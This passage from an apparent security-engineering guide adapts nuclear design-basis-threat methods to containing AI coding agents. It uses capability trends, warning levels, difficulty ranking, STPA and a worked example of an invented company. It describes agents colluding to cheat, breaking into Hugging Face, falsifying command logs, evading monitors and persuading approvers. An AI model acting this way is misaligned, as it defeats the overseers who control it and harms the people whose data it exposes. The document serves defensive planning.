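After September 11, interim measures arrived much sooner than the new threat statement. The NRC issued its first security order on February 25, 2002, five and a half months after the attacks and fourteen months before the order that changed the design basis threat (NRC, 2009). Plants had to start preparing for large fires and explosions while analysts were still deciding how many attackers to assume. But the NRC didn't put similar requirements into its permanent regulations until March 2009, so the interim measures lasted seven years.

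The 2007 rule's requirements were, according to NRC (2007), similar to those already in force, so plants had the 2003 improvements during the long wait for the rule.

These dates don't capture every change. The NRC says it reviews the threat regularly, and it can change the classified details without a new public rule. Citing news reports, the Congressional Research Service says the commissioners split two to two in January 2009, with one seat vacant, on a staff proposal to give attackers more capabilities in those details. The tie left the weaker assumption in force. The payroll company should decide in advance which level applies if its reviewers disagree, and for high-grade losses it should be the higher one.

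### How fast agents outgrow a statement

A delay of 17 months matters much more when the adversary is software. METR measures agents' abilities by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow about tenfold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18, the two ends of the IAEA's suggested range, and more than 25-fold in the 17 months that the vehicle rule took.

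The company can also choose how much growth it will accept between reviews and set the review interval from that. Fourfold growth is two doublings, which take 7.2 months, so a company that accepts fourfold growth has to review the statement every 7.2 months. The margin in the statement then has to be at least a factor of four.

Even 7.2 months is too long if the company needs time to act on the review. If engineers take two months to improve the defences after each review, the old defences have to last 9.2 months, and time horizons grow almost sixfold over that period. To keep that growth within fourfold, the company has to review every 5.2 months or improve the defences faster.

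The review interval depends heavily on how quickly time horizons double. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. At seven months, time horizons grow only about 3.3-fold in a year, and an annual review would be enough. But METR also reported in the same note that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. With two estimates from 2026 so close together, a company should plan for the faster rate.

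Forecasts of particular models can go out of date even sooner. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March 5, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

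The trend describes the best public models. The payroll company's agent doesn't improve much while the company keeps the same model and tools, so most of the improvement comes when it upgrades. A company that skips a year of releases and then installs the newest one gets about ten times the time horizon at once, so it should review the statement when it upgrades as well as on scheduled dates.

### What a time horizon measures

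METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times per task. Then it fits a curve that relates p, the agent's chance of success, to t, the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

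A ten-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the company still needs a separate entry for speed.

A 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for a barrier that an agent can attack repeatedly. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an agent with a horizon of two hours at 80% success and ten hours at 50% would have a horizon of about fifty hours at 20%. Five independent attempts at 20% give a 67% chance of at least one success. This extrapolation is rough, because METR doesn't fit the ends of the curve separately, but it suggests that the usual 50% horizon understates what a persistent agent might manage.

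Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Its main tasks include cybersecurity, which is closely related to defeating containment, but nobody appears to have shown that that ability doubles at the same rate.

Agents may do worse still on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measurements with data on real tasks inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's own new tests, models did worse on work that calls for judgement than on work with a checkable answer.

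A break-in probably falls between these two kinds of work. A company network is as messy as any real workplace, but an agent can tell at once whether it has opened a database. Hiding from a monitor is harder to check, because the agent may get no sign that someone has noticed it. Agents' skill at breaking in could therefore grow faster than their skill at staying hidden.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the scale itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so their finding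 matters less for today's longer horizons.

The doubling time is more dependable than any one model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would shift the 7.2-month interval by about three weeks, which hardly matters. But a systematic error in the human times could move an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn an assumed twenty-hour break-in into a 46-hour one.

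The company can reasonably use the doubling time to schedule reviews, but it should base the skill entry on its own tests. A time horizon also omits access, the number of copies and luck. On Thursday, the payroll agent got in through a setting that a contractor had left open, and a much weaker agent might have found it too.

### Events that call for an early review

These triggers suit agents better than the nuclear list:

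| Trigger | Entries to check first | What to do until the review is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Skill, speed and concealment | Keep the old model in the job and test the new one on a copy of the system |
| A new tool or credential | Access, including what other agents could do with it | Withhold it |
| More copies | Number and cooperation | Keep to the old limit |
| A near miss | Skill and persistence | Pause every agent with the same access and save the logs |
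| An incident elsewhere | Any entry that the incident would have exceeded | Look for the same weakness at home |
| A test result above the assumed level | The attribute that the agent exceeded | Remove any access that could lead to a high-grade loss |

The company decides when to install a model, grant a credential or start more copies, so it can require the review before each change. This will annoy engineers who want new tools quickly, but most reviews can be short. For example, a credential that opens one test database may affect only the access entry. A supplier might also change a model without changing its name, so the company should ask for a fixed version or advance notice.

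Near misses and outside incidents happen without warning, and someone has to recognise them. OpenAI's staff saw failed or limited attempts two months before the Hugging Face intrusion but didn't grasp their importance. At the payroll company, the engineer who reads the log could open a review the same day whenever an agent has done something the statement assumes it can't or won't do, even if nothing was lost.

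A scheduled review is still necessary because small changes accumulate. Twelve credentials granted over six months might together give an agent access to the bank details, even if each one seemed harmless and worth no more than an hour's thought.

### Warning levels for agents

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed a warning system that resembles the IAEA's preset levels. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, they borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for major threats. An "indicator" is a behaviour that might signal a loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred. They chose seven indicators:

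- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals;
- manipulation of users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goals that worked in training but cause harm in new situations;
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 1 means researchers have seen indications only in controlled conditions. The level rises to 2 with isolated incidents in real use and to 3 with consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

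The distinction between indicators and indications is useful because it makes people say what they are watching for before they see it. The levels are harder to apply, because level 4 lists several conditions without making clear whether one is enough. If measurable harm is enough, a single deleted customer database could count as level 4, but if all the conditions have to hold, a very serious incident might not. The proposal also leaves specific countermeasures to later publications, whereas the IAEA attaches measures to each level in advance.

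The payroll company could keep the idea but choose signs it can measure. Scheming is almost impossible to detect from a log, but it is easy to count an agent's attempts to use credentials nobody granted it. If an agent normally makes two such attempts a week, forty in one night should raise the level, whatever the cause.

Two raised levels would probably be enough. At the first, agents lose write access to shared systems, an engineer approves every large transfer, and someone reads the log every four hours. At the second, the company stops every agent that has a route to a high-grade loss. Anyone on call should be able to raise the level, but only a named person who has read the evidence should be able to lower it. Staff need to rehearse both levels, or they may discover during an emergency that payroll can't run without one of the restricted agents.

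Each temporary measure needs a date by which someone must make it permanent or remove it, and it should stay in force until they decide. If it expired automatically, the protection could lapse by accident during a busy week. Without a date, it might last for seven years, as the American fire measures did.

### When to lower the level

A statement that can only become stricter will eventually make agents useless, and people will start working around it. Better evidence sometimes justifies a weaker assumption. Suppose the company raised its persistence entry after an agent apparently spent 60 hours attacking a server. If investigators later prove that a person was using the agent's account, the longest remaining case is 34 hours, and the company can lower the entry. The person's attack may still belong in the company's ordinary security planning. The company can also lower the access entry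 when it permanently removes a tool.

A year without an agent breaking in is weak evidence for reducing the design basis threat, because break-ins are rare and the company's defences may have prevented them.

Suppose the skill entry is forty hours, and a manager cites Naam's figures to propose dividing it by 33 because agents do so much worse on real tasks than METR's measurements imply. The new entry would be little more than an hour, and the company could drop an expensive second barrier. The data are relevant because the company's network is also a real workplace, but they describe tasks that researchers gave to agents, with an 80% success rate. An agent attacking payroll needs to succeed only once. The company should test the agent on its own barriers before changing the entry. If well-designed tests with many attempts show that the agent can't manage even a five-hour break-in, a reduction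 is reasonable until the next model arrives.

To tell whether a proposal to lower the level rests on evidence or cost, reviewers can ask whether they would accept equally good evidence for raising it. For example, one blog post should not persuade them to halve the entry if it would not persuade them to double it. If a budget request came before the new test, they should get a second opinion from someone whose budget would not benefit from the change.

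Cost can still justify a lower level for lesser losses, but the company should say so openly and leave the evidence-based figure unchanged. Rewriting the evidence to match the budget would mislead whoever conducts the next review.

For each reduction, the company should keep:

- the old and new entries, with the date of the change;
- the evidence, when it arrived, and any evidence against the change;
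- the expected saving and the date when someone first estimated it;
- the names of the people who proposed, approved and opposed the change;
- the defences that the company may now remove;
- the event that would reverse the decision, such as a new model.

The organization should wait at least one review cycle before dismantling anything that might take months to rebuild, such as a second barrier, whereas an engineer can restore a number in the statement in a minute.

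## Where a fixed threat statement misleads and what can supplement it

Good procedures can limit industry pressure on the threat level, delays in revision, and self-testing by sites. Designing against one fixed adversary causes other problems, which remain even when everyone follows the procedures carefully. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave the design basis threat as an example of traditional tools that lead to misleading numbers, discussions about the wrong things and bad decisions.

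### What the statement leaves out

A plant that has prepared for eight attackers may still lose to nine, or to eight who use a route its analysts never considered. Attackers gather the resources they think they need, or look for a target they can beat with what they have. Durán, Wyss and colleagues write in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* that attackers can also choose a scenario that a facility's analysts never listed, or go to a different facility. An attack slightly beyond what the threat statement covers may therefore be more likely than one it does cover.

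The payroll company's agent can't move to another company, but it can choose between routes within this one. The agent had no threat statement to read on Thursday, but searching about four hundred routes has nearly the same effect as knowing where the gap is.

Because the threat statement lists attributes, it can cover a route it doesn't name, but not an attribute it leaves out. An entry for twelve hours of searching would have covered the contractor's open setting. But if the company's table had no row for cooperation, its engineers would have tested each agent alone and found nothing wrong.

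No method can guarantee that people have thought of every threat, so the company can choose some defences that work whatever the cause. For example, the one-hour hold on large transfers gives an engineer time to stop a leak whether it began with a mistake, a planted instruction or two agents working together.

### A pass can hide a narrow escape

Nuclear analysts often measure a site's security by the probability that it would defeat the design basis adversary's best attack. Durán and colleagues point out that this probability changes sharply when the adversary is close to the system's breaking point and hardly at all otherwise.

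Suppose the payroll company assumes an agent capable of a break-in that would take a skilled person 40 hours. One barrier fails at 42 hours and another at 400. Both pass, but a slightly better model would get through the first. If engineers strengthen the first barrier until it fails only at 120 hours, it still passes, so a manager who sees only pass or fail will think the money was wasted. The same manager would see an upgrade from 39 to 41 hours as a great success, because it turns a fail into a pass.

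Testers can go above the threat statement's level by giving the attacking agent a bigger head start in each test until the barrier fails. They can then report the head start at which it failed.

A pass can also discourage people from thinking about security. Once the board has its result, an engineer who suspects a weakness the statement doesn't cover has to argue against a document everyone has signed. Having no statement would probably be worse, since the engineer would have no agreed standard to argue from. The company should still give staff time to look for attacks the statement omits, and reward them for finding one.

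### Why the statement gives no likelihoods

A manager with $100,000 to spend on security would like to know which threat is most likely. The design basis threat doesn't provide this. Safety engineers usually calculate risk as

R = P × S × C

where P is the probability that something starts to go wrong, S is the probability that it then leads to harm, and C is the amount of harm. This works for pumps, which break at random.

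Attackers respond to the defences, so P depends on S and C. Suppose agents try to leave the payroll company's sandbox a hundred times a year, eighty times through the package server and twenty through the ticket system, and one attempt in ten succeeds on either route, so the company should expect ten escapes a year. If it closes the route through the package server, the formula predicts two. But if every blocked agent tries the ticket system instead, there will still be ten, and if half of them give up, there will be six. The benefit depends on how agents react to the closure, which the old figures don't show.

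For human attackers, Wyss writes that an estimate of P has to cover whether a group exists, wants the outcome, finds a weakness, obtains the tools, accepts the risk and the cost, and prefers this target to all others. A political event or a new weapon could change any of these overnight. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 study that established probabilistic risk assessment for American reactors, concluded a year later that the method could not quantify security risks.

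Congress directed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which guards American nuclear weapons, to seek advice from the National Academies, which led to the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011). The committee was asked how to augment the design basis threat. It advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security for the weapons sites "at this time", because there was no comprehensive analytical basis for defining a creative adversary's strategies or their probabilities.

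The committee found three weaknesses in the existing approach. Planners had not dealt adequately with the way security measures depend on each other, with coordination between the sites and outside organisations, or with the range of attack scenarios. It recommended what it called a "total systems approach", which analyses all the measures at a site together. It also wanted sites to:

- write down a range of specific objectives that an adversary might have;
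- consider a comprehensive range of capabilities and tactics;
- keep track of the information an adversary could obtain;
- add creative scenario generation to their usual assessments of vulnerability.

The National Research Council still saw a use for some risk assessment techniques, but warned that none could remove cultural barriers within an organisation or determine how much security should cost. One committee member dissented in part, calling for a single body with responsibility for the security system and authority over it. The public version of the report is abbreviated because the committee judged some of its findings too sensitive to publish.

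The case against using probabilities is weaker for some agent behaviours. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't reacting to the company's defences, so the company can count these errors and decide how much to spend on preventing them. It can also count cases of overreach, but has to count again after closing a route. It has no sound basis for estimating the probability of deliberate evasion. Wyss also accepts that estimates of attack probability are useful in the short term, when intelligence points to a particular target.

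### Rank scenarios by difficulty

Sandia's alternative replaces the probability of an attack with its difficulty. For each scenario, analysts identify the least capable adversary that would have a good chance of success, which they call the "threshold threat". Risk then consists of what happens in each scenario, how difficult it is and how much harm it does.

Durán and colleagues score an attack scenario on twelve factors, six for preparing the attack and six for carrying it out. The factors include the number and training of the attackers, their tools, help from insiders, ingenuity, stealth and commitment. Scores run from 0, for something most people could manage, to 4, for something that usually takes elite forces or a state. They describe what the scenario requires, whoever the attacker is.

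The payroll company could use six factors that suit software. For preparation, it scores participants, extra access and expertise. For execution, it scores ingenuity, concealment and persistence. The overall difficulty is the square root of the sum of the squared scores:

d = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆²)

Five scenarios might come out like this:

| Scenario | Preparation scores | Execution scores | Difficulty | Grade of loss |
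|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a scratch folder | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Low |
| The coding agent finds an open setting and copies out the bank details | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 2.6 | High |
| The coding agent puts the bank details in a ticket, and the email agent sends them to a client | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 3.5 | High |
| The coding agent gets a harmful change to the pay program past a reviewer | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 3.6 | Middle |
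| The coding agent breaks the access system through an unknown flaw | 0, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 3 | 6.2 | High |

The company should address the second scenario first because it is the easiest way to cause a high-grade loss. Spending on the access system instead would leave the bank details as easy to reach as before. Closing the open setting and checking for others like it raises the difficulty of the easiest high-grade attack from 2.6 to 3.5, so the company should spend on the ticket system next. The harmful change to the pay program can wait because two other scenarios are easier to carry out and would do more damage.

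Durán and colleagues describe a trial on a generic small reactor design. Experts scored 14 scenarios and found that melting the core was generally very difficult. One attack was only moderately difficult, but a simple change to the reactor building would fix that weakness. Damage that released no radiation was fairly easy to cause, and the lost operating time could cost the owner a lot of money.

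The arithmetic is rough. One score of 4 counts as much as four scores of 2, and Sandia chose equal weights because its research had found no reason to use unequal ones. The scores also depend on experts' judgement, so the difference between 3.5 and 3.6 is not meaningful.

A more serious problem is that the difficulty of a scenario can fall suddenly when the attacker is software. Wyss prefers difficulty to likelihood partly because difficulty changes more slowly and predictably, which is reasonable for human attackers, who need time to recruit and train. But a new model might reduce the expertise score for the last scenario from 4 to 1 and the ingenuity score from 3 to 1, which would cut its difficulty from 6.2 to 4.0 in a day. The company therefore has to rescore its scenarios whenever it changes the model, and it can only rank scenarios that somebody has thought of.

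### Start from losses and control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, helps to find scenarios without first describing an adversary. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, divides it into five steps. For the payroll company's coding agent, they might go like this:

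1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is the exposure of forty thousand people's bank details. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to it, such as an agent having access to live payroll data without anyone being able to stop it in time.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The head of engineering sets the rules, the engineer applies them through permissions and the gateway, and the agent works on the code. The log carries information back up to the engineer.
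3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts ask how taking it, or failing to take it, could create a hazard.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** A late shutdown might follow from a delayed alert, or from a rule that the engineer needs a manager's approval.
5. **Write constraints.** One might be that the on-call engineer can cut off any agent without approval.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the action "cut off the agent's access", they might produce these answers:

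| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What if nobody does it? | The engineer is on leave, and no one else reads the log |
| What if doing it causes harm? | The agent stops halfway through an update, leaving the pay program half old and half new |
| What if it happens too early or too late? | The agent copies the records at three, and the engineer reads the log at nine |
| What if it ends too soon? | The engineer restores the agent's access while the contractor's setting is still open |

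The analysts would ask the same questions about opening a setting. They would soon notice that a contractor could open one but nobody had the job of closing it. The agent used that gap on Thursday, and the analysts could have found it without estimating the agent's skill.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in AI developers' published safety frameworks. The frameworks named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it, though the companies may have such a person. The paper then applied STPA to a generic developer whose coding agents can change the company's own software. One hazard was a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual abilities. It also found that a shutdown command could come too late, even if the overseers had correctly recognised the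 danger, because the approval process was slow.

A related method has been used to study how good controls decay through ordinary work. People grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to detect anything, and review more code with the same staff. Each decision may be sensible, but they all weaken the controls, often at the same time. A company can watch for this by tracking how old its exceptions are and how long it takes to act on an alert. The method assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it suits error much better than evasion.

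STPA can also change what engineers decide to build. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, used it to plan an AI data centre that hostile states could not easily penetrate. Starting from the losses they wanted to prevent led them to question what the building needed to do. They chose fixed software, no networking, very few staff on site and a service that tolerates delays. They were sceptical of the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose system.

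STPA has no scale for ranking what it finds. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to prioritise their hazards because they lacked the operational data, and they warn that other analysts would plausibly produce a different set. STPA also cannot replace the threat statement, because a constraint that an engineer must stop the agent "in time" is useless until someone specifies how fast the agent is.

### What to add first

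Each of these additions deals with only some of the problems:

| Problem | What helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses an attack outside the statement | Creative scenario sessions, followed by difficulty ranking | Time from people who know the system and people who don't |
| A pass hides how close the system came to failing | Testing until the barrier fails | More test runs and a safe copy of the system |
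| People stop thinking once they have a pass | STPA, with regular checks for decaying controls | Expert time, and an argument about who is responsible for what |
| The statement can't rank spending | Difficulty ranking; measured rates for ordinary errors | New scores for every model |
| Nobody has imagined the attack | STPA, and defences that work whatever the cause | More delays to ordinary work |

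A small company should probably start by testing its barriers until they fail, since it already has the tests. A first difficulty ranking might take four people an afternoon. STPA takes longer, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as rigorous but labour-intensive. Comer and Young needed subject experts and a facilitator, although they report that agreeing on a strategy early cut two months of work to two days. The payroll company could reserve STPA for agents that might cause a high-grade loss.

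Using an AI model to draft the analysis would save time but add another system to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the result. The contained agent should not analyse its own containment.

### Systems too capable for any statement

All of these methods assume that people can roughly judge what an agent could do. They may be unable to do so for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that no system specification could contain a superintelligence indefinitely. Strong containment could still give people time to find better solutions by preventing the system from immediately copying itself out of the data centre or taking it over.

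A margin offers little protection in this case. Whether the company multiplies the skill entry by eight or by eighty, it still assumes that the stronger system would attack in ways that the company's testers can understand and imitate. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar limit in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, where they consider it an open question whether their framework would apply to superintelligence.

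The essay *Option control* describes the ideal as an AI system having no option with a non-trivial chance of leading to a takeover. The system's motives would then no longer matter for preventing one. Many people who discuss AI alignment assume that this is unrealistic for a superintelligence. According to the essay, the best argument for their position is that only another superintelligent agent could stop it.

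Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They hypothesize that safeguards can rest on limits in computation, information theory and physics that intelligence does not remove. One example is the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so a cleverer codebreaker has no advantage. They want to make attacks more expensive and easier to detect, so that people have time to respond, but they don't promise perfect containment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on this idea and suggests measures such as physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, which could make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible.

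*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critical commentary, replies that humans have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm reached machines that had no network connection, and a person who holds a key can be talked into giving it up. The commentary describes requiring several people to approve an action as more promising. If a system can persuade any one person 20% of the time, and each person decides independently, it would persuade all three approvers only 0.8% of the time. But over fifty such attempts, it would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and a single argument that works on all three people would remove most of the benefit.

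As the critics point out, a physical limit protects only the part of a system it applies to. A one-time pad keeps a message from an agent that lacks the key, but the payroll company's agent may need to read the message to do its job. Physical limits are therefore most convincing as an argument for withholding access altogether.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) shows how much this can limit a system's usefulness. The proposed centres would protect AI models from the most advanced states with one-way data links, fixed software and very limited physical access. RAND says they can be built now with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other work. Even in these centres, people would read the model's answers, so a sufficiently persuasive model could still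 influence the outside world.

The payroll company can specify in its threat statement when the statement stops applying. This might be when a model gets through every barrier the company can build, or gets through one in a way the testers can't explain. Raising the assumed level again would then be pointless, and the company should withhold any access that could lead to a high-grade loss, as it does with other threats it can't defend against. The company should agree on this rule before anyone has tried such a model, because the model will probably also be the most useful one available.

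## A complete example for a company running coding agents

Brackwater is an invented company that makes appointment software for 900 medical clinics and runs 2,000 coding agents. Its threat statement shows how the steps fit together. All figures about Brackwater are invented, while figures from real incidents have a named source.

All the agents use one rented model. They do about 20,000 jobs a day. Each job runs on a disposable machine for no more than 12 hours. An agent can change the code of one project, run tests on a database of made-up patients, and reach four outside services: a package server, two documentation sites and an error tracker. The live database, which holds the records of three million real patients, is on the same internal network behind a gateway that blocks agents.

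*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) distinguishes "least privilege", which limits what an agent can reach, from "least agency", which limits what it may decide. Brackwater limits both. An agent can write code but can't approve its release, and it can't decide that a job needs more access. Each agent has its own credentials, so the logs show which agent took each action.

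ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Brackwater's agents don't handle patient records, but they change the software that does. The first page of the statement therefore records that the company is going beyond this advice with the chief technology officer's approval.

### Three losses

Following "Step one: decide which losses containment must prevent", Brackwater words each loss without mentioning its cause. A full list would be longer.

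| Grade | Loss | Behaviour classes the company plans for |
|---|---|---|
| High | Records that identify 100 or more patients leave systems that Brackwater controls | All five |
| Middle | Brackwater cannot send a repair to its clinics for more than 24 hours | Error, overreach and manipulation |
| Low | Engineers lose unfinished work that they can restore or redo within a day | Error |

A leak that affects fewer than 100 patients counts as a middle-grade loss.

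### The evidence and its gaps

Brackwater's agents did 3.6 million jobs in the past six months. Engineers found 212 cases in which an agent changed or deleted the wrong files, 31 cases of overreach and none of evasion. Reviewers caught only 14 of 20 violations that testers had planted, so the true number of overreach cases is probably closer to 44. There could also have been about four undetected cases of evasion (3 ÷ 0.7), or more if an evading agent is harder to catch than a planted violation.

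Published accident reports show how little time there may be to react. In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) reports that the founder of PocketOS said a coding agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Both are users' own accounts, so Brackwater gives them medium credibility. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells products that protect companies from such damage. Brackwater also can't calculate an accident rate from that count without knowing how many jobs went well.

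Brackwater bases its assumptions about cooperation between agents on the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts. Around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded output of a command, although all the falsifications investigators saw were obvious tests.

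The statement lists four gaps:

- The investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the break-in.
- Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest came from a research model that nobody can rent, so the case may overstate what Brackwater's model would do.
- Brackwater has never searched its logs for outsiders' instructions, so it doesn't know how often its agents meet them.
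- Nobody has tested whether the 2,000 agents can leave each other messages.

### The table of attributes

Brackwater sorts its evidence by the rules in "Step three: sort the behaviours and describe each by its attributes". For evasion, it adapts a threat model that Anthropic wrote for Claude Mythos Preview. In that threat model, an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Brackwater adds the figures that its engineers need for high-grade losses:

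| Attribute | Error | Overreach | Manipulation | Evasion | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials held | Its own 3 | Its own 3 and 4 that staff left exposed | Its own 3 and 1 that the outsider stole | Its own 3 and 4 exposed ones | All 6,000 and 4 exposed ones |
| Unattended work | 12 hours | 136 hours | 90 days of repeated attempts | 212 days, in short spells | 212 days, passed from agent to agent |
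| Copies acting together | 2,000 making the same mistake | 1 | 2,000 that read the same text | 1 | 2,000 |
| Skill (hours a skilled person would need for the same break-in) | None needed | 48 | 48, plus the skills of a ten-person criminal group | 48 | 48 |
| Shortest time to the loss | 9 seconds from the first wrong command | 195 minutes from the first unauthorised access | 195 minutes | 195 minutes | 195 minutes |
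| Concealment | None | May falsify its account of what it ran | Hidden in the planted text | Alters any record it can reach | Agents share ways to hide |
| Knowledge of the defences | None needed | The whole statement and annex | Everything the agent can read | The whole statement and annex | The whole statement and annex |

Most of the figures include a fourfold margin to cover the time each version of the statement has to last. Brackwater reviews the statement every six months, and its engineers need about five weeks to act on a review, which makes 7.2 months. That is two doublings at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

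In Brackwater's own tests, the model completed a break-in that would take a skilled person 12 hours, and four times that is 48 hours. The longest run that Anthropic examined had 34 hours of active work, and four times that is 136 hours. The agents at Hugging Face took just under 13 hours to get from one machine to administrative access across several clusters, and a quarter of that is about 195 minutes.

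The figure of 212 days is rougher. In the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first note on the message board dates from May 12, and the outage that led staff to clear the board began 53 days later, on July 4. Four times 53 is 212. No single agent worked for the full 53 days, but later agents could pick up what earlier ones had left. Brackwater therefore has to keep its logs for at least 212 days. The IAEA notes that designing a new facility against a stronger adversary than the current assessment identifies may save on later upgrades. Because its log store is new, Brackwater keeps all its logs for two years.

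The number of copies is 2,000, with no added margin, because only Brackwater's staff can start an agent. One engineer argued for a much lower number, reasoning that if GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% share of the activity meant 5% of the agents, only about 60 of the 1,200 would have used a publicly available model. The security team kept 2,000, because the 5% shows how models behaved in one incident and doesn't limit how many copies could cooperate.

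An agent can also be wrong about the defences it faces. OpenAI found that most of its agents already had the correct answer to their task but believed that a stricter check would reject it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which didn't raise their scores because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Brackwater therefore doesn't assume that an agent will stop once it has what it was asked for.

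### Exclusions and who answers for them

Under the rules in "Step four: set the level and decide who answers for anything above it", each exclusion needs a reason, a person or organisation that answers for it, and a plan. Brackwater's statement has three:

| Excluded case | Reason | Who answers for it | What the company does if it happens | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Brackwater rents its model and holds no weights | The supplier | Sends its logs to the supplier the same day | Brackwater hosts a model |
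| A leading state cyber agency steers the agents | Twelve security staff could not stop it | The chief executive accepts the remainder | Stops all 2,000 agents and disconnects the live database while clinics work from printed lists | A warning names clinic software as a target |
| Overreach that causes a low-grade loss | About 88 cases a year cost $35,000, and preventing them would cost $90,000 | The head of engineering | Restores the work and records a near miss | The yearly cost passes $90,000 or the model changes |

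The second exclusion could lead to a high-grade loss, so Brackwater needed another organization to agree to respond. An incident-response firm signed a contract and took part in a rehearsal. The national cyber agency offered advice but wouldn't promise to stop an attack. Brackwater therefore took its agents off the program that exports patient records, and eight human engineers now maintain that program. This makes the loss less likely, and the chief executive signed off on the remaining risk.

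The first draft had two other exclusions. One read, "Agents reaching live patient records: excluded, because the gateway blocks them." A reviewer struck it out because the gateway is one of the defences the statement is meant to test.

The other excluded cooperation because the model had refused to harm outsiders in every test, but those tests used one agent at a time. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Refusals are therefore evidence about motive, but a test of one agent can't show what it will do when others urge it on.

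### Scenario one: an accident

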